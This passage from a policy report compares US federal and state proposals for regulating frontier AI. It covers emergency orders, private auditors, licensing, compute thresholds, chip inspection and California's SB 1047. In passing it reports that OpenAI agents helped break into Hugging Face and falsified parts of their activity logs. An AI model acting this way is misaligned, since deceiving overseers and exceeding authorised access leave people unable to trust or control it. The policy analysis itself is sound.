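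If the open connection also violates the developer's own framework, or the minimum rules for frameworks, the attorney general can sue, as can state attorneys general who have joined the reporting system. A judge can order compliance and impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. But the attorney general can decide not to sue, and an ordinary federal lawsuit can last months or years, during which testing may continue.

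The faster route goes through the secretary. An organization that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary has no deadline and no duty to act. The secretary can issue a provisional order after the developer has had notice and a chance to fix the problem, or without these steps if the danger leaves no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

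The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days or 7 days after that decision, whichever comes first. If the developer applies on day 10 and the secretary decides on day 40, only 5 days remain to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on the current facts.

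A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge reviews whether the secretary acted lawfully and gave a reasoned explanation, but does not reassess how dangerous the model is.

A provisional order gets much weaker review. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, judges the secretary's own order. No court may review it until the secretary issues a final order, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapses without a final one, the developer gets no ordinary court review. Fable's 18-day suspension would have fitted within those 45 days. The secretary must notify congressional committees within three days but need not publish the order. The secretary may not repeat a provisional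 order on the same facts, which limits the abuse but does not rule it out.

Disobeying an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day. At revenue of $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about

$70 billion ÷ 365 = $192 million a day,

so the maximum is roughly 5 percent of its daily income. If the order covered a product that earned more than $10 million a day, it would be cheaper to pay than to obey. The stronger deterrents are an injunction, which the court must grant once the government proves a violation, and up to 10 years in prison for anyone who willfully disobeys. Neither helps if the weights are already public. An order binds the developer and people who knowingly act together with it, but strangers who downloaded the model earlier could carry on using it.

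Under Trahan's revision, the same case could end much sooner, because the Office could order the company to cut the connection as soon as it accepted the evaluator's finding. The Office would have to defend a modest engineering demand in court instead of a claim that catastrophe was imminent.

| Stage | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | The developer picks a licensed organization | The government assigns one |
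| After a failed audit | The developer must reply but has no clear duty to make the correction | The Office can order the correction |
| Main point in court | Whether the company broke its framework or the federal rules, or whether the risk was imminent and catastrophic | Whether the ordered correction was justified |
| Main discretion | The attorney general's decision to sue, and the secretary's to declare an emergency | The Office's decision to order a correction, and how demanding to make it |

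Correction orders also carry the risk that an inexperienced official might require a company to retrain a model when cutting a network connection would be enough. Retraining can take months, whereas a company can cut a connection in a day. The Office will need engineers who can judge which correction a problem requires.

### Private auditors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Both versions rely on private evaluators to do most of the testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long used a similar arrangement, letting employees of aircraft makers certify much of their companies' work on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who had this role.

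Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after wrong readings from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's final report of 2020 found that information had not reached the FAA. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the software and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this but did not report it. In a company survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Boeing also made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

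The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these faults. Verification organizations are not the developer's employees, and they must send their findings directly to the government. A late change like Boeing's would require a supplementary report if it overturned an earlier finding, although the organization would first have to notice the change. But in the July bill the developer still chooses the organization, so one with a reputation for strictness could lose clients.

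An experiment in India suggests that this matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories in the state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors chosen by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that pollution was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

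This is good support for the government assignment in Trahan's revision, but the researchers changed several things at once, so assignment alone may account for only part of the improvement. Also, nobody can remeasure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe the way an engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Government staff could still repeat particular tests, such as whether an agent can break out of its environment.

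Defenders of private verification say the government cannot do the work itself. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an effective part of a sound system. In-house review would not have prevented every failure either, since the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

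The argument about staff is partly right for AI. CAISI is small and cannot pay industry salaries, but private evaluators can. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, also hopes for "a competitive marketplace" of verifiers. Competition could improve testing methods, provided evaluators compete on accuracy rather than for developers' favor. But very few companies would reach the bill's top tier, so checking their evaluators would take far fewer than 10,000 people. The 80 to 150 technical staff in the Federation of American Scientists' plan for CAISI could probably repeat a useful sample of tests, but the July bill does not fund any such staff.

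The bill also gives evaluators immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when someone can prove willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Few organizations might enter the market without that protection, because insurers may refuse to cover losses this large. But the immunity leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work, which makes government rechecks more important.

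After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, forbids companies from interfering with those employees, and limits delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind them. An AI law could follow the same pattern, leaving routine assessments to private organizations while government staff examine capabilities that no one has tested before.

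### The rival designs

Other proposals would give the government less to do and act at different points, two of them before anything has gone wrong. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Incident reporting would be voluntary, and testing tied to deployment could miss models like OpenAI's research prototype. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down.

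An emergency order is useless if the developer can't carry it out, so a kill switch would be a sensible addition to the FRONTIER Act. It would not replace the monitoring and reporting rules. OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July once it understood what they were doing, but it didn't understand until more than a week after the break-in began.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and publishes recommendations but does not regulate companies. This separation lets its investigators criticize the regulator too, as they did when they examined how Boeing and the FAA had assumed pilots would react. An independent board with the power to demand records could have examined how OpenAI's safeguards and response worked in the Hugging Face attack, which the investigators OpenAI invited agreed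 not to examine. The board would still need another body to act on its findings.

Another bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of it in November. The same month, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap that combines mandatory incident reports, liability rules, and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Because that authority applies to deployment, it might not cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

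On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of rules that would apply earlier and more often than those in the July bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its elements. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside them. The government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

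Embedded evaluators could notice a problem within days that a twice-yearly report might describe months later, though they may come to share the outlook of the company staff they work alongside. The waiting period in Amodei's outline would apply even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model, whereas the July bill requires the government to justify each stop.

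## Licensing and prohibition: the most restrictive proposals

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could train a new model unless the government found a reason to stop it. Licensing would instead require the company to get permission first. Politicians and campaigners in the United States have proposed AI licenses since 2023, but most of their plans would control the release of models rather than their training. Two proposals would clearly require permission before training: a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, and a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also ban superintelligence.

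### Six proposals, 2023 to 2026

The industry brought the idea of licensing to Congress. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the license away. He did not specify the threshold, though he gave the example of a model that could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

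The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework in September 2023. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. A license would therefore depend more on the company's procedures than on the danger of any one model. The framework left open whether a company would need the license before training a model.

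In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a more specific plan. Their plan, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a model but would need a license only to release it. The body would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, so a tendency to resist human control would count only if it added to one of these threats. The license would also set how widely the developer could share the model. The senators suggested that the oversight body could be an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

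Hawley and Blumenthal asked for less in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing program at the Energy Department. The department could demand the model's weights, code and training data, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no passing standard, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had failed every test.

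Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nonetheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme certain to grow into active regulation, and notes that it provides no new funding. Under the bill, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements and automated monitoring of AI hardware. It would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. The bill went to a committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no floor debate since.

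ControlAI, which lobbies legislators about the risk of human extinction, goes much further. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, in circulation by May 2025, would turn CAISI's predecessor into an independent regulator, funded by industry fees and led by commissioners from both parties. A developer would need a license to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, and would have to show how it would manage the risks and shut the model down. Data centers above a certain size and applications built on a licensed model would also need licenses. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

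The brief would also ban models of any size that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of their assigned environment or improve other AI systems. Taken literally, the last ban would outlaw ordinary engineering, because AI companies already use models to write code for their next ones.

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Under the bill, anyone who built or deployed superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

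The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover new models trained with as much computation as GPT-4, which the public first used in March 2023.

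The sponsors present the pause as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, recalls that Meta once said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their models became too dangerous to operate. Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, told Roll Call that it preferred "a more measured approach".

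### How the government would enforce a license

A license is of little use if a company can train a large model without anyone noticing. Chips are harder to hide than software, and frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialized ones. Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, so a government could start by recording who buys each one. Under the 2024 Senate framework, companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would report big transactions and verify their customers' identities.

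A chip could also help to prove where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This can expose smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing, and companies already own millions of chips that predate any such system.

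The next step is to register large clusters, but the proposals set very different thresholds. The 2024 framework suggested 10^20 operations per second, the level in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In theory, a cluster of that size can perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. ControlAI would require a license at 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of the framework's level. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second in typical training, so ControlAI's threshold is roughly 100 chips. Those chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 operations.

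Many university clusters would exceed ControlAI's limit, as would the small testing cluster that the Federation of American Scientists wants for CAISI. The low limit makes it harder to split a forbidden run among many unregistered sites, but it could overwhelm a new agency with applications from people who pose no danger.

Developers would report each planned training run, and inspectors would need a way to check the reports. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a method. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it is working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the developer to show which run produced each snapshot. They would then repeat small parts of that run to see whether the record is genuine.

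Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that chips work at 40 percent of their full speed and a run lasts 100 days. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes about 29,000 H100s. If the country has 2.9 million registered chips, a secret run uses 1 percent of them, and the probability that a random check of 300 chips finds at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95.

A run of 10^25 operations uses only 0.1 percent of the chips, and the same check catches it with a probability of 0.26. Both figures assume that the snapshots are tamper-proof and that the developer uses registered chips.

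Electricity use is another clue. With cooling, 29,000 chips draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. The smaller run draws about 4 megawatts, which would be easy to hide among a large data center's ordinary work. One bill already includes site inspections. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would require the Energy Department to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center and would give the department inspection and subpoena powers to verify the data, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

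### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its reach

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is *h* months, then after *t* years a developer can match a model that once needed 10^26 operations by using

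10^26 × 2^(−12*t*/*h*).

| Halving time | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |

Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, about three years ago. On the central estimate, a developer could now build the kind of model that threshold was meant to cover with less than half the compute of even ControlAI's 10^25 threshold. On the slowest estimate, the developer would need more than 10^25 but well under 10^26.

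The true rate could be higher or lower. Ho and colleagues' later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measured capability with benchmark scores, found somewhat faster progress. But Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the gain appears only when models are trained at very large scale. If so, small developers catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

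A fixed threshold still covers whoever trains the largest models, because those developers keep using more computation, but over time it misses some developers who can reach a particular level of danger. To cover them all, the agency would have to keep lowering the threshold, and more companies would need a license each time. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make this slow, because a new definition proposed by the energy secretary would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. ControlAI's bans on particular capabilities would also apply below the threshold, but the regulator would have to find out which small models had those capabilities.

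### What nuclear licensing controlled and cost

The United States has licensed one dangerous technology, nuclear power, in this way for 70 years. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may build or operate a plant without federal permission. Originally a company needed one permit to build and a second to operate; since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. The government also licenses reactor operators and tracks the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at every operating plant.

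A nuclear license could arrive too late to be useful. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was estimated early on to cost about $75 million and ended up costing more than $5 billion. It received its full operating license in 1989 but never entered commercial service, because state and local officials had refused to take part in an evacuation plan and its owner had agreed to close it. More recently, NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing a single design for certification. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new power reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012.

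Opponents of AI licensing conclude from the history of nuclear power that a regulator can stifle a useful technology while trying to make it safe. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971 by replacing coal and gas. Building more reactors would presumably have prevented many more deaths.

But licensing was only one reason that American utilities stopped building nuclear plants. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected in the 1970s, and interest rates rose. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labor. It also found that safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment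 buildings. Regulation may have caused some of the supervision costs, so the study does not settle how much licensing was to blame.

Supporters of AI licensing point to the safety record of American nuclear power. No member of the public is known to have died of radiation from an American commercial reactor, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Licensing alone does not explain this, since Japan also licensed its reactors. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the 2011 Fukushima accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

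The differences between nuclear power and AI support both sides of the licensing debate. A reactor accident happens in one place, but AI models can be copied over the internet, so a mistake with AI might spread much further. That is a reason to require permission earlier. But nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had numerical safety goals since 1986. A frontier AI agency would have no comparable method, so its officials would have to grant or refuse licenses largely on judgment.

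The Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted, a change that both sides could accept. The FRONTIER Act would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote American business, whereas ControlAI would prefer it to be outside the department.

### Incumbents and the price of a license

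The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep competitors out. Altman's 2023 proposal could be an example, since OpenAI would have been among the first to get a license.

Hawley now shares the concern. In September 2026 he criticized AI executives for supporting measures that he said would give them a role in writing their own rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would make companies liable for harm caused by agents they designed recklessly. A liability law creates no licensing office for the industry to capture, but it mainly works after the harm is done, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

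Supporters of licensing reply that a high compute threshold spares small companies. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40 percent of full speed. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million, and a company that can afford this can also afford $5 million for a license application. A run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million, so the same application adds more than a third. This reply therefore weakens as the agency lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. Simpler applications for smaller models would help, and ControlAI suggests automatic approval for applications substantially similar to one already licensed.

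### The cost of waiting

A pause delays useful models along with dangerous ones. Casar told reporters that the bill would not stop all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Much specialized research could continue. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took less than a thousandth of 10^25 operations to train. But scientists also use large general-purpose models, including for AI safety research.

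Sanders argues that this harm is worth accepting because society can make up for a delay but not for a catastrophe. This is a strong reason for a short pause, though some patients would die before a delayed treatment reached them. It is a weaker reason for a pause with no end date. The Sanders-Casar pause would last until an entire department was fully staffed, and the European AI Office took 18 months to appoint a head of AI safety. A president or Senate that wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty. Congress could limit the delay by making the pause expire after a fixed period unless it voted to extend it. Some in the industry also object to any pause that binds only American companies. The bill would have the government seek international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would begin without them.

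### Who would hold the power

The power to forbid training also lets a government choose who may train. Commerce officials made Anthropic's newest models unavailable in June without publishing a reason, and a licensing law could let them stop a company before it had a product. The Risk Evaluation Act creates a different danger, because the Energy Department could collect the weights of every American frontier model, and a foreign spy or domestic official who wanted to misuse them would need access to only one place.

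The June episode also supports the case for a licensing law, because officials improvised that restriction without one. A statute could give companies published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The commissioners ControlAI proposes would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. These protections would make favoritism harder, but only if courts let Congress prevent a president from dismissing the commissioners. They also protect only companies from abuse. ControlAI's brief does not specify whether its bans would apply to the military, so a government might deny powerful AI to everyone but itself.

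Even if officials were honest, licensing would leave the most capable models under the control of a few companies. Developers of open models would find it hardest to get a license, because they cannot control what people do with weights they have published. The 2024 framework partly solves this by allowing open release of low-risk models. Supporters can also argue that the cost of training already limits frontier development to a few companies, and that a ban on superintelligence would keep those companies from building it too. But neither the 2024 framework nor ControlAI's brief limits what a license holder may charge or whom it may refuse to serve. Governments usually impose these limits on companies they protect from competition, such as electric utilities.

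### A crime that nobody can yet test for

Sanders and Casar narrowed the central definition in their superintelligence ban before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, dated September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The September 23 bill covers only systems that exceed human performance across most of them. An examiner would still have to decide which people and tasks to use for the comparison.

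If a model does better than the median adult on 85 of 100 tasks and better than a leading specialist on 30, it is superintelligent by comparison with the median adult but not with the specialist. Under the bill's other definition, a system is superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

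The Risk Evaluation Act has a stricter definition. A system must be able to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The Act also leaves the comparison group undefined, but this vagueness does much less harm than it would in a criminal law, because the definition only guides research and advice to Congress.

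Sanders and Casar partly address this by regulating warning signs that testers can look for now. According to Roll Call, their bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Testing institutes already measure some of these abilities. But OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack, so a ban on models that can deceive people might cover models already in use.

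The new department could set a measurable limit for each ability, but a model under every limit might still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine. Until it published those limits, developers of models too small to fall under the pause would have to guess whether the ban applied to them.

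## What the American states have enacted

Congress has passed none of these proposals, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but none lets an official stop a training run or a release. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that went further, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Its successive drafts show which powers legislators had already given up.

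### SB 1047, draft by draft

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024). The April 2024 draft would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to receive developers' safety plans, yearly certifications and incident reports. The Division would have charged developers fees to cover its costs. The draft would also have barred developers from starting to train a model while there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe.

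California's governor can already proclaim a state of emergency. The Division would also have worked out in advance which AI events might justify one and what the governor could then order.

Amendments in June moved the Division to the state's Government Operations Agency and put it under a five-member board. From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a model (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was strictly true, because private auditors would have granted the certificates. But the requirement came close to licensing, because developers could not have released a model without a certificate and the state would have decided who could grant one.

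In August Wiener removed the Division. He also removed the penalty for perjury and relaxed the legal standard for developers' safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic had asked him to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Pluribus News reported that companies would now face civil penalties only after harm or a threat to public safety, and that dropping the Division would probably make the bill cheaper.

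| | April 2024 | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | Frontier Model Division, funded by fees | Division under a five-member board, funded by fees | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with no fees |
| Before training | Safety plan and means of shutdown; no training at unreasonable risk | Safety plan and means of shutdown | Safety plan and means of shutdown |
| Before release | No release at unreasonable risk | The same, plus an auditor's certificate from 2028 | No release at unreasonable risk |
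| Outside audits | Optional | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |
| What a court could order | Shutdown or deletion of the weights, but only after harm or an imminent threat | The same | An injunction for any violation |

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's rules on compute thresholds and audits, and the agency's guidance on preventing catastrophic harm. It would have had no power to stop AI development. Its members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, although one seat was reserved for someone from the AI industry.

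The attorney general would have had more power than the board. Earlier drafts let a judge intervene only after harm or an imminent threat, but the final bill allowed an injunction for any violation. The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to block the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Stopping a training run would have been harder, and would probably have required proof that the developer had skipped a precaution, such as preparing a means of shutdown.

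The final bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, the same deadline as in the FRONTIER Act. An event counted as an incident if it merely increased the risk of a catastrophe, for example through a critical failure of technical controls. The bill would arguably have required OpenAI to report its compromised service before the break-in at Hugging Face, though the company could have disputed that the compromise made a catastrophe more likely. The bill's ban on risky models would not have stopped OpenAI's hacking test, because the ban exempted training and "reasonable evaluation".

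The April and June drafts required developers that sold access to their models to publish uniform prices and forbade them to discriminate unlawfully among customers. These rules, which were later dropped with little notice, would have limited the power of the few companies able to meet the law's requirements. The federal licensing proposals mostly ignore the problem of these companies' power.

### The arguments over SB 1047 and the veto

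Supporters included the Center for AI Safety and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning. The committee's staff argued that the duties were modest because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and largely matched what developers already claimed to do.

Some objections led to changes. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers could claim an exemption for a harmless model only before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed the exemption. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a kill switch into models that other people download, so the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

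Another problem with open models was harder to solve. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone had retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute threshold. Yet a model's behavior can change with very little retraining. The committee's staff cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-4's training, and OpenAI's guidance that roughly 200,000 tokens can start to change a model. That is

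13 trillion ÷ 200,000 = 65 million

times less text. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much modification. The final bill asked for reasonable care instead of a guarantee, but it kept the threshold. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed it, calling the August amendments "more about optics than substance" because they did little for universities and open-source developers.

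The Senate passed the final bill 29 to 9 (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly that it selected models by their cost and computing power (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he raised no specific objection to the board.

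The point about small models is a sound criticism of any compute threshold. It can't fully explain the veto, though, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His point about high-risk settings suits hiring software better than frontier models. OpenAI's research prototype, for example, helped break into Hugging Face without being deployed outside the company.

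The two bills differed most in what they required developers to do. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Sen. Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting their recommendations.

### The three frontier laws

The three laws that passed are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two.

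| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Funding | No charge on developers | Assessments on large developers | Assessments on large developers |
| Published by developers | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model; audit results |
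| Sent to the state | Incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Registration; incident reports within 72 hours | Registration; incident reports; quarterly risk summaries; audit reports |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Penalties sought by the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |
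| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

California's SB 53 sends incident reports to an office that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state can pass these reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, so a report could reach someone with emergency powers. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the guidance that the Frontier Model Division was supposed to write.

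A million dollars is a small penalty for a frontier developer. At revenue of $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much in under eight minutes. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation, or $14 million for a $140 million run, but only if there was harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report, a false statement or a company's failure to follow its own framework, even if nobody has been harmed.

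New York's law lost its strongest provision after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

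New York gained a dedicated office inside a department that supervises banks and insurers. Cooley (2026) reports that New York and Illinois both require large developers to pay assessments toward the cost of administering their laws. The new office should therefore depend less on the state's general budget than CAISI depends on congressional funding, though it still has to recruit people who understand frontier models.

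Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The audit requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits, the Illinois audits check compliance rather than the safety of the models.

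Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, warns that the Illinois agency must build new systems to handle so much technical information. Carahsoft would profit from that work, but the warning is plausible because emergency managers do not normally review evaluations of AI models.

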